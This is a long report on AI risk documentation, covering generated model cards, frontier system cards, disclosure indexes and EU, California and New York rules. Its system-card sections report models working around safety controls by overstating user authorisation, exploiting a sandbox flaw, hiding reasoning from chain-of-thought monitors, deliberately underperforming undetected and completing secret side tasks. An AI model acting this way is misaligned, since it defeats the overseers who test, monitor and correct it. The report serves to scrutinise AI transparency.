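The completeness result is unsurprising, because the judges counted how many of the 31 questions each card answered. Human-written cards in the test set averaged about 700 words, while those by GPT-3.5 averaged about 4,000, which is more than most people would want to read about a small model.

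Liu and colleagues also had GPT-4 score how well the retrieved passages supported each answer, from 0 to 100. All seven language models did worse on risks than on test results. These are the scores for four of them:

| Language model | Bias, risks and limitations | Summary of test results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 71 | 85 |
| GPT-4 | 64 | 86 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55 | 83 |
| Llama 2 70B | 32 | 64 |

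An unsupported statement can still be true. A language model may correctly write that systems trained on web text often repeat stereotypes, even if the paper doesn't mention it. But the reader can't tell this kind of general claim from a finding about the model the card describes. GPT-3.5's answers about risks averaged 305 words and contained about one link per hundred answers, so readers had almost no sources to check.

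### Why risk fields are harder to fill

A program can copy a model's parameter count from a paper, but many papers say little about who could get hurt. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *MetaGAI*, using 2,541 sets of documents, each with a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page for the same model or dataset. Language models drafted and edited a reference card from each full set. The researchers then gave ten language models only the paper and counted how many of the reference card's completed fields they also filled in.

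On average, the ten filled in more than 70% of fields such as model details and performance, but less than 50% of those on ethical considerations. The amount of information in the sources explained 31% of the variation in difficulty between fields. When the sources contained nothing about ethics, the three models that drafted the reference cards tended to produce similar placeholder-like answers, which were more fluent versions of "More Information Needed".

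The benchmark can't show whether a card names the right risks, because its reference cards are also largely machine-written. Two doctoral students rated the edited cards clearly above unedited drafts, which is some reassurance, but their scores agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.44). One of the three language models used as judges showed no significant agreement with one of the students.

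The same group tried to fill the gaps with text from other cards. *AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that first searches the model's paper for up to ten rounds, stopping when new searches add little. If a field is still blank, the program adapts text from popular, unusually complete cards for similar models. It is meant never to borrow facts such as the developer's name, but it may borrow limitations and ethical considerations.

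Borrowing text from other cards repeats the problem with warnings copied from a base model, since two models with the same architecture can have quite different biases. In one published example, even the licence is labelled as borrowed from other cards. It may be correct, but a company that relies on a wrong licence could end up in court.

People and language models disagreed about how good the results were. The table shows average scores out of 5. The human scores come from two groups of master's students who rated 50 model cards.

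| Source of the card | Students, group 1 | Students, group 2 | GPT-5-nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 3.98 | 3.50 | 4.29 | 4.33 |
| AdaQE-CG | 3.74 | 3.32 | 4.33 | 4.46 |
| CardGen's method | 3.71 | 3.24 | 4.32 | 4.43 |
| Language model in a single pass | 3.18 | 2.95 | 4.24 | 4.37 |

Both groups of students preferred the human annotators' cards, while both language models slightly preferred AdaQE-CG's. One of those models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had also written all the machine drafts, so it was judging its own output. The students' preferences are therefore a better guide for a developer deciding whether a draft is good enough.

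### How often drafts invent content

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* gives the clearest figures. One of its two programs only reorganises an existing card under standard headings. In a test on 48 cards, it kept a median of 93.8% of the original content, but 10.1% of the sections contained something invented, mostly in non-technical areas. The other writes new cards from a model's files. 54% of these cards were entirely correct, and most of the rest had a few minor errors.

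These rates would be tolerable if developers checked every draft, but if nobody does, a site with millions of models would end up with a great many false statements. Newer language models probably invent less than the ones in these studies, but no model can accurately report the result of a test that nobody ran.

### Should developers use generated drafts?

The case for drafts is strongest for developers who would otherwise write nothing. Writing a card by hand takes time, and some developers don't know where to start with risks. A draft list can show them dangers they hadn't thought of. RiskRAG can also suggest some kinds of misuse that existing cards rarely mention, because it draws on incidents as well as cards. For the anime model, 13 of its 25 suggestions came from incidents.

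But drafts can pass on the gaps in their sources. Liu and colleagues found that only 15% of 2,495 human-written cards mentioned bias. They warn that papers may overstate a model's strengths, and they worry that cards will become more alike and that developers will stop raising new issues. If developers publish the drafts unchanged, later programs will retrieve them as if they were independent human warnings, and the same few risks will look better established with each round.

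A draft may also let developers skip the thinking that the section was supposed to prompt. Mitchell and colleagues wanted the ethics section to show what developers had considered while building the model. A program that runs just before upload can't supply that, but it could make the card look as if someone had done the work. If every model on Hugging Face got a generated risk section, the share of cards with a substantive one in audits like those of 2024 would rise from about 2% to nearly 100%, even if nobody had run any new tests.

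One answer is to attach evidence to each statement. In MetaGAI, the drafting models had to give a word-for-word quotation, a source and a confidence level for every answer, so that a person could check it quickly. This would catch many invented statements. It helps less with risks borrowed from another model's card, because the quotation proves only that someone wrote it about the other model.

*LITMUS* goes further by retrieving published evidence. This works well for risks that researchers have studied often, but poorly for those they have rarely documented, which are also the ones a developer is least likely to know about.

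Another answer is to require a human to confirm the draft. The RiskRAG paper says the tool's errors pose limited risk because developers are expected to correct them. But most developers left the default text in the risk sections of their templates, which suggests they may not correct a draft either. They would probably click a single "approve" button without checking the text. It would be better to make them respond to each risk separately, by giving a test result, marking the risk as untested, or explaining why it doesn't apply. That would take more time, but readers could see which risks someone had examined.

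### One model, three risk sections

The example below shows how a draft could help. Its speech-recognition model for television subtitles is made up, as are all the text and figures. Participants in the RiskRAG study read about a real incident in which such a model invented violent language, particularly during long pauses in speech.

| Method | What the card might contain |
|---|---|
| Open question about known or foreseeable issues | "The model may make mistakes, especially with accents." |
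| Generated list | "Invents speech during long pauses." "Misrecognises regional accents." "Exposes private conversations." Suggested remedy: have a person check the subtitles. |
| Tested statement | "We ran the model on 200 recordings with a pause of at least ten seconds. It added words that nobody had spoken in 14 of them (7%). When we cut the pauses first, this happened in 3 (1.5%). We haven't tested regional accents." |

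The developer answered the open question truthfully but vaguely, and didn't think of pauses. The generated list includes pauses, but a broadcaster can't tell from it whether this model mishandles them or how often. From the tested statement, the broadcaster knows to cut long pauses before transcription and to test accents itself. The developer might never have run that test without the list, but still had to find 200 recordings and listen to them.

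## What do the largest AI companies report about their own models?

The largest AI companies publish far more about risks than most developers on Hugging Face. Their system cards can run past 200 pages and often include bad news about the new model. But the companies write mainly about dangerous capabilities and misbehaviour by the model itself, much less about social bias, and hardly ever about the people who label data and moderate content. Outsiders can't repeat many of the tests. A Norwegian research centre that studied one of Anthropic's cards concluded that the card understated how serious some declines in safety were.

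### Two system cards from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model under two names. Anyone can use Fable, which blocks some requests about biology and hacking. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted people and organisations can access it directly. The table shows roughly how many pages each main subject takes up.

| Subject | Pages |
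|---|---|
| Misaligned behaviour | 49 |
| General abilities, such as coding and mathematics | 40 |
| The model's own possible welfare | 27 |
| Chemical and biological weapons | 16 |
| Cyberattacks | 14 |
| Misuse of agents, and attacks on them | 13 |
| Political bias, social bias and elections | 7 |

Only about three of the last seven pages concern stereotypes about social groups. Anthropic tests for these with the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, a standard set of questions that can lead a model to answer with a stereotype. Page counts are a crude measure because charts take up space, but layout is very unlikely to explain such a large gap.

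Misaligned behaviour is behaviour that goes against the intentions of the model's developer or user. In Anthropic's automated tests for such behaviour, Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse overall than Claude Opus 5, another of its models, but better than Mythos 5. Anthropic also found, through internal monitoring, that the model worked around safety controls, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It says this happened in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it monitored, which could still mean hundreds of cases in ten million responses. An outside tester saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed test environment, to read files outside it.

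Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It thinks the model can't yet replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one, but holds this view "with some uncertainty".

Anthropic tested whether a version of the model without safeguards could run an online influence campaign. That version scored in a range the company associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seems too easy for current models and the targets were simulated people. Both objections are fair, but a company that can set aside an alarming score after seeing it has a lot of discretion. Readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have raised the same objections to a reassuring score.

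OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, is a web page that opens with seven points about safety. The first is that Astra can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Astra is OpenAI's first model to reach the cyber capability level the company calls Critical.

Most of the other points are favourable. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. It also better resisted prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model will read. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks, up from 96.23%.

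OpenAI monitors its models partly by reading their chain of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem. Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put anything incriminating in it. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, the model could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

None of the seven points is about social bias. The closest is a statement that Astra handles high-risk conversations better, including those with users under 18.

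OpenAI tests the model's replies to harmful requests mainly on hard cases that earlier models handled badly. This makes progress easy to see, but as OpenAI points out, the error rates don't show how often the model goes wrong in ordinary use. For example, the results show that Astra gives teenagers safer answers about eating disorders than the earlier model did, but not how many teenagers will get an unsafe answer.

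### Each company has its own outline

These companies don't share a template. *AI Transparency Atlas* compared cards from five of them in late 2025 and found large differences in scope and emphasis. The table combines the paper's descriptions of the Google, xAI and Meta cards with the two cards from September 2026.

| Card | Subjects that stand out |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Misaligned behaviour, how far to trust the company's own assessment of it, the model's welfare |
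| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Use of the model inside the company, users under 18, attempts to bypass safeguards |
| Google, Gemini 3 | Training data, architecture, sustainability, extreme risks |
| xAI, Grok 4.1 | Refusals, resistance to attack, knowledge with both peaceful and harmful uses |
| Meta, Llama 4 | Environmental footprint, compressed versions of the model, safeguards, community governance |

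The companies' model cards use different headings, which makes it hard to look up the same fact about different models. For energy use, Google's card has a section on sustainability and Meta's has one on the environmental footprint, but Anthropic's has no such heading.

A company's outline can change very little from one model card to the next. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, went through Anthropic's November card section by section. The section numbers match those in the September card, including 3 for cyberattacks and 5.1.3 for influence campaigns. Anthropic therefore seems to have its own template. If it works like templates elsewhere, subjects already in the outline get attention at every release, while someone has to argue for adding a new one.

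The companies also correct their cards after publication, which volunteers on Hugging Face rarely seem to do. OpenAI revised the Astra card on three dates in September. It corrected some health scores after finding that it had set up the test wrongly, and removed a chart to reduce confusion. It also added a warning that a lack of observed failures doesn't prove the model is reliable in other settings.

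### Who tests for social impacts?

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) measured how much detail developers and outsiders give on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the work of labelling data and moderating content. The study scored 186 reports that developers published with new models and 183 later sources, 152 of them entirely by outsiders. Each source got 0 for no mention of a subject, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for results with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to put the results in context.

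The developers' reports averaged 0.72 and the outside evaluations 2.62. Part of this gap comes from how the team found its sources. It searched for outside evaluations of each subject and, among papers, kept only those that had passed peer review, so every evaluation it found was bound to have results. A developer's report scored zero on every subject it left out, but outsiders who never studied a subject, such as privacy, didn't lower the outside average for it. The comparison is therefore good evidence that developers leave subjects out, but weaker evidence that outsiders test more carefully.

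Reuel and colleagues also conclude that developers now report less on bias and the environment than they used to. Meta is a clear case for bias. Its reports for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 all scored 3, while the four later Llama reports scored 0 or 1. (Meta kept its score of 3 for environmental costs in all but one of the seven.)

Across all developers, environmental scores have fallen more steadily than bias scores. The average environmental score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. The average bias score fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 but rose to 1.09 in the third, its highest level in over two years. Different companies release models in different quarters, so a change in a single quarter may be due more to which companies published than to a trend.

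Anyone with access to a chatbot can fill some gaps by testing it for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how many people labelled its training data, in which countries and for what pay. Only 12% of developers' reports contained any information on this work.

### Products built on the models

A system card for a model may not cover the products that companies build with it. An AI agent, for example, is a product that uses a model to carry out tasks, such as booking travel or editing files. Its behaviour depends on its tools, memory and permissions as well as on the model.

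The 2025 AI Agent Index examined 30 leading agents, using public information up to the end of that year and correspondence with developers. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* (2026), only four had a system card of their own: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers published no results from internal safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and none from outside tests for 23.

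The researchers looked for public information to fill in 45 fields for each agent and found none for 198 of the 1,350 fields, or 15%. The blanks were concentrated in a few areas. For agents that operate a web browser, 64% of the safety fields were blank, compared with 43% for chat agents. Browser agents are also among those that act with the least supervision, so their mistakes could do harm before anyone noticed.

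Anthropic's September model card can help developers who build agents on Claude, because it reports attacks on coding, computer and browser agents separately. But it isn't enough on its own. A company that buys access to Claude and builds a shopping agent chooses the agent's permissions itself, so Anthropic can't test whether that agent will hand over a customer's payment card details to a fraudulent shop.

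### Rankings depend on what they measure

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators, from tests of dangerous capabilities to protection for whistleblowers. The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. It gave evidence collected up to 3 June 2026 to seven outside experts, who graded the domains they knew about. Anthropic came first with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

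The results look very different beside the scores for social impacts from Reuel and colleagues:

| Company | Detail on social impacts (0–3) | Detail on bias (0–3) | Safety Index score (0–4.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 1.18 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| Google | 1.17 | 1.80 | 2.01 |
| DeepSeek | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.47 |
| OpenAI | 0.74 | 1.47 | 2.28 |
| Anthropic | 0.51 | 1.22 | 2.66 |
| Mistral | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.33 |

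The four large American companies rank in exactly the opposite order on social impacts as on the Safety Index. The two projects cover different periods, and the social impact scores average several years of reports. Still, which company is most open depends on the topic. For example, Anthropic writes at length about whether its models might deceive people, but Reuel and colleagues gave it zero for its reporting on environmental costs.

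The experts' grades also reflect both disclosure and conduct. The experts judged how companies had responded to incidents and whether they worked with the military, and each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator. A low grade can therefore mean poor safety work, poor disclosure of good work, or views that the experts disliked. The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

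*AI Transparency Atlas* put xAI among the best developers, with about 80% of the available points. It used software to check whether public documents covered each subject in detail. The Safety Index's experts gave xAI a D- for risk assessment, and one of them saw "gaping holes" in its tests. A long document can score well when a program looks for subjects and badly when a specialist judges the work. (xAI's standing on the Safety Index also fell in 2026, so some of the difference may reflect a real change.)

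The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford University project, is broader still, with 100 indicators that range from how companies build a model to how people use it. Reuel and colleagues point out that the edition they examined, which covered 14 models, assessed risk tests only in general terms, such as whether a developer had reported any evaluation of unintentional harm. The index is more useful for judging a company's overall openness than for finding out what the company tested.

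### A checklist for tests of weapons knowledge

STREAM is a checklist for reporting benchmark tests of chemical and biological dangers. Its developers consulted experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. It has 28 criteria in six groups:

| Group | Example of what a company should report |
|---|---|
| Relevance to the threat | Which scores would show that the model has, or lacks, a dangerous ability |
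| Test and scoring | The number of questions and how the company graded the answers |
| Elicitation | What the testers did to get the model's best performance |
| Results | How uncertain the scores are and how many times the test ran |
| Baseline | How human experts did on the same test |
| Interpretation | What evidence would have overturned the conclusion |

Some criteria are alternatives to each other, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For example, a company that has people grade the answers can skip the criteria about grading by software.

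Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers scored each criterion separately. All three researchers then settled disagreements and invited the companies to comment. McCaslin also helped write STREAM, so the study isn't an independent check of whether its criteria are the right ones.

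OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory knowledge, but only 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic met at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google at most 5 of 19. A report that combined the best practice from all three would have met 16 of 23, so the companies could improve a lot by copying each other. For instance, all three used versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about problems in laboratory work, but only Google gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave scores for human experts.

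None of the three met the remaining seven criteria. Most notably, no company gave an example question, fully described its elicitation, or said what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Elicitation matters because a low score may mean only that the testers didn't try hard enough. Stating that evidence in advance would limit the discretion that Anthropic later used with its influence test.

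Small omissions can change what a reader concludes. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on the virology test, which suggests the new model was no more dangerous. But OpenAI used an easier version of the test, in which the model picks one correct answer. When SecureBio, which created the test, required models to pick every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio didn't publish its recommendation to use the harder version until after the o3 report, so OpenAI couldn't have followed it. But OpenAI could have warned that its version might be too easy to show a difference between the two models.

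Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with older Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the others. The comparison is imperfect because the experts had taken the harder version of the virology test. Still, it suggests that the model is about as good as a specialist or better, whereas Google's comparison showed only that it was somewhat better than the previous model.

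This evidence makes a strong case that companies need a checklist, but all three reports came out before STREAM, so their scores are a baseline and can't show whether a checklist changes what companies publish. A proper test would score later reports the same way and compare companies that adopted STREAM with companies that didn't. Even then, it would be hard to separate the checklist's effect from that of new disclosure laws, or of companies having seen their own low scores.

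### Can readers rely on a long report?

A company can disclose a problem and still play it down. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives an example from June 2026. CAISS, an AI security centre at the Norwegian research institute Simula, compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google, but did not test the models.

In its launch announcement, Anthropic described Mythos 5's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8". The model card included results from a UK government institute, which found the model about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Mythos 5 was also worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling conversations about self-harm. CAISS considers this the clearest sign that Anthropic presented the model as better than the evidence showed.

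Both descriptions could be accurate, because misbehaviour can be rare on average and still have become much more common in one kind of task. A sevenfold rise might be from 0.1% to 0.7% or from 10% to 70%. But someone who read only the announcement would have missed the change. CAISS found similar declines in OpenAI's documents for GPT-5.5, so it doesn't regard this as a problem with Anthropic alone.

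CAISS also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depend on Anthropic's internal software, very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't use. It thought Anthropic did better than OpenAI and Google at comparing its model with competitors' and at disclosing contamination, which is when a model has seen test questions during training. But Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

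Another criticism was that Anthropic had added a safeguard that made the model worse at certain advanced tasks without telling the user. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suggests that the company replaced this safeguard. Two days after publication, Anthropic changed the card's description of its safeguards on AI development work to say that a request that triggers the safeguard now goes to an Opus model instead.

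Anthropic's *Risk Report*, a separate document from August 2026, uses the company's evidence to judge overall risk. The part on misalignment rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment.

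Anthropic also lists reasons why its argument could be wrong. The models might have stronger covert abilities than it believes, they might recognise tests more often, and their abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger. Some kinds of misalignment might also be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

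Anthropic published the risk report only in redacted form, so the public can't fully check the argument. Anthropic may have had good reasons for each redaction, but readers can't judge how much the missing text matters without seeing it.

Independent reviewers with fuller access could help, but according to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests in the period the institute covered. Outsiders do test some models. The research group METR tested Mythos 5.1, for example, and Anthropic reports that the findings fit its own view that the risk from automated AI research is low. But some companies pay their outside testers, and others reveal little about what the testers may publish. Timing can also weaken outside tests. OpenAI disclosed that it had used a model widely inside the company for some time before outsiders finished testing it.

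Even an honest report depends on how the model behaves during tests. A model that can tell it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and testers may not notice if it can also hide its reasoning. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks undetected. Anthropic considers this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. OpenAI reported similar findings about Astra, but they came mostly from tests in which the company told the model to evade monitoring, so they show what the model is able to do rather than what it does unprompted.

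### Reasons for withholding detail

Security is the strongest reason to withhold details. Publishing a full set of questions about making a biological weapon could help someone make one. It could also spoil the test, since later models might learn the answers in training. Reed and colleagues accept both concerns but argue that a company could usually publish one example with the dangerous parts blacked out. Under STREAM, a company that withholds a sensitive detail can still get credit if an outside party confirms it. Companies can report the number of questions in a test and the uncertainty of a score without raising either concern.

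Commercial secrecy explains other gaps. Developers worry that details about training data and methods would help competitors, according to *AI Transparency Atlas*. Anthropic, for example, describes its training data only as a "proprietary mix" of public web text, other datasets and text from AI models. In other cases, the developer doesn't have the information. Someone at a nonprofit told Reuel and colleagues that companies renting out computing power won't reveal where their data centres are, which makes it hard to work out emissions.

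Other people they interviewed gave less flattering reasons. One, from a for-profit developer, described the environment as a "touchy subject" on which companies report nothing for fear of looking bad. Another said that bias wasn't a priority "given the current political climate" and that "it's something we downplay". The same person said that companies often run tests like these only if they help to sell the product, affect business results, "or if regulation forces us". These were anonymous half-hour interviews, so they can't show how common such motives are. But such motives would fit the fall in environmental reporting, since developers were able to do it a few years earlier.

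## What does the law require, and has it changed what is published?

The European Union and California now require some developers to document their models, and New York will from January 2027. Each law covers either general-purpose models or only the largest models, so most developers on Hugging Face have no duties under them. The laws contain little about social bias. One visible result is that OpenAI has published a new framework, but the company's system cards don't include the risk ratings it promised there. The laws are so new that it is hard to say whether they have improved disclosure.

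### General-purpose models in the EU

The EU AI Act has special rules for providers of general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks competently. The language models behind chatbots are an example. Providers are the companies or people who develop these models and put them on the EU market. Those outside the EU have the same duties.

The European Commission's *Article 53* page, which includes the amendments of July 2026, gives four main duties:

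- **Documents for regulators:** The provider records how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. It hands this over if the AI Office, the Commission's own regulator for these models, or a national authority asks.
- **Documents for other companies:** Companies that build products on the model must get enough information to understand what it can and can't do.
- **Copyright:** The provider needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law.
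- **Training data:** The provider publishes a summary of the content it used for training, based on a template from the AI Office.

Only the training summary has to be public. Someone who wants to know whether a model treats older people worse has no right under Article 53 to see the test results.

The EU AI Act's annexes list the minimum contents of the first two sets of documents. *Annex XI* requires the documents for every general-purpose model to include methods for detecting bias in the training data, "where applicable". Its second part requires test results and the method for identifying limitations, but only for the most capable models. *Annex XII*, which covers the documents for other companies, has no item on bias, test results or limitations.

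Article 53 mentions test results for all models and says that other companies should understand a model's limitations, but a provider that worked through the annexes item by item could leave out both the results and the limitations.

### The Model Documentation Form

Providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary Code of Practice. Those that don't follow it have to convince the European Commission another way. The code includes the Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which is in effect an official template for a model card. Each field has boxes showing whether the answer is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model, but no box for the public.

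These are the fields closest to the subjects of a risk section:

| Subject | Suggested length | Regulators | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses, or restricted ones | 200 words | On request | Yes |
| Products the model suits, or doesn't suit | Up to 300 words | On request | Yes |
| How the provider cleaned and processed the data | 300 words | On request | Yes |
| Methods for finding unsuitable data, such as child sexual abuse material | 400 words | On request | No |
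| Methods for dealing with bias in the training data | 200 words | On request | No |
| Test results | No field | – | – |
| Known limitations | No field | – | – |

A provider can fill in the first two fields without including any warnings, because it may describe either suitable or unsuitable uses. Mitchell and colleagues' 2019 outline has separate questions for each.

The bias field is also easy to satisfy. It covers the methods the provider used, "if any", so "none" is a valid answer. It applies to the training data and not the model's behaviour, so a provider could describe a filter that removes racist web pages without mentioning that the model still makes every nurse in its stories a woman.

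Companies that build on the model don't receive this field, although some badly need it. For example, a company that wants to use a language model to screen job applications would learn how the provider cleaned the data but not what the provider did about bias. The company could argue that Article 53 entitles it to more information. The AI Office has opened a channel for such complaints, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

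Regulators don't automatically see the field either. They have to request it, give a legal basis and a purpose, and limit the request to what they strictly need for a particular task. A vague answer could therefore sit in a company's files for years without anyone reading it. (Companies that follow the code keep the form for at least ten years, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.)

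The appliedAI Institute's *Code of Practice Position Paper* criticized a 2025 draft for withholding information about a model's architecture, data management and energy use from companies building on the model. The form now gives these companies a short description of the architecture and of how the provider processed the data, but energy use is still disclosed only to regulators.

### The most capable models

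The Act has stricter rules for the most advanced models, those with "systemic risk". Their providers must deal with large-scale dangers such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. Annex XI also requires them to document their test results and, where applicable, their adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave.

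The Code of Practice has a separate chapter for these models, which requires the provider to give the AI Office a safety and security report on each one. The report covers the risks the provider assessed and its safeguards. It is the closest EU equivalent to a system card, but it is mainly for the regulator. A provider might have to cover bias in the report, since fundamental rights include protection from discrimination, but only if the harm could be very widespread.

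### The open-source exemption

Providers of open-source models don't have to prepare the documents for regulators or for other companies, unless the model has systemic risk. To qualify for this exemption, they must let anyone use, modify and share the model, and publish its parameters, its architecture and information about how to use it. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

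Openness is a poor substitute for the missing documents. A provider can qualify for the exemption without disclosing any of a model's faults, so outsiders may have to find them by testing the model themselves. A popular open model can therefore have "More Information Needed" under its risk heading without breaking these rules.

### When the EU rules apply

The July 2026 amendment, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed other parts of the Act but not the enforcement of these duties.

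| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties begin for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce them |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties begin for models that were on the market before August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk AI systems begin |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products |

The 2027 date for older models comes from guidance that the European Commission (2025) issued before the amendment.

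The AI Office can demand documents, test a model itself and order a provider to reduce a risk. It can also impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). The postponed rules for high-risk systems may eventually matter more for bias, because those systems include software that screens job applicants. But the rules apply to particular products and uses, not to every uploaded model.

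### California's SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", who have used more than 10^26 calculations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) to train a model, including any later fine-tuning. The developer must have done that many calculations itself, so a hobbyist who fine-tunes someone else's model isn't covered.

Frontier developers have to publish a transparency report whenever they release a new model. The report gives the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. It also gives the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and any restrictions on use, but none of this information is about the model's faults.

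Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the transparency report, including the results and how far outsiders were involved. They must publish and follow a framework for managing these risks. A system card or model card counts as the transparency report if it contains the required information, so a company that already publishes one may need to add only a few paragraphs.

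The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must be able to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. The unfair rejection of a million job applicants by a model would not meet this definition.

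Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they made the statements in good faith and the statements were reasonable at the time. They can black out trade secrets and security details, but must describe what kind of material they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years.

Only the state's attorney general can sue under the law, for up to $1 million per violation. The ban on false statements applies to all frontier developers, but the penalty applies only to those above the revenue threshold, for whom $1 million is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. An analysis by the California Assembly shows that lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it by adding the good-faith exception and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

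### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and uses the same definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

New York differs from California more in who enforces the law. It is creating an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the department's power to write further rules as broad, so the requirements could become more detailed than California's.

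Both state laws may be short-lived. In September 2026, US senators were negotiating a draft bill that would override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

### Legal documents and voluntary cards

The table compares the legal documents with an ordinary card on Hugging Face. New York's report will resemble California's.

| | Hugging Face card | EU form | EU safety report | California transparency report |
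|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to write one | Nobody | Providers of general-purpose models, except most open-source ones | Providers of the most capable models | Frontier developers; the part on risk only if they have over $500 million in revenue |
| Risks covered | Any known or foreseeable issue | Bias and unsuitable material in the training data | Large-scale harm, including threats to fundamental rights | Mass casualties or over $1 billion in damage |
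| Is an answer compulsory? | No | The information mostly is, but its format comes from a voluntary code | As for the form | Yes |
| Is it public? | Yes | No | Not in full | Yes, apart from redactions |
| Who checks it | Readers, if anyone | Regulators, on request | The AI Office | The attorney general, who can sue afterwards |

The voluntary model card has the broadest question about risk and anyone can read it, but developers can ignore it. The documents required by law are harder to avoid, but they cover fewer risks or have fewer readers.

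Most models on Hugging Face fall outside all of these duties. The student's hotel review classifier does one task, so it isn't a general-purpose model, and training it took a tiny fraction of the computing power specified in California's definition. RinKana's translation model falls outside them for the same reasons. A larger open model that can do many tasks would come under the EU rules, but would usually qualify for the open-source exemption. These laws are therefore very unlikely to raise the share of cards on the site that state a risk above 2%.

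### Changes in what companies publish

The clearest sign that the law has had an effect is OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, which the company describes as "focused on specific regulatory obligations". It covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, all of which are on the Commission's list of systemic risks. Loss of control is new, at least as a formal category. OpenAI's older, voluntary Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it, according to the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies.

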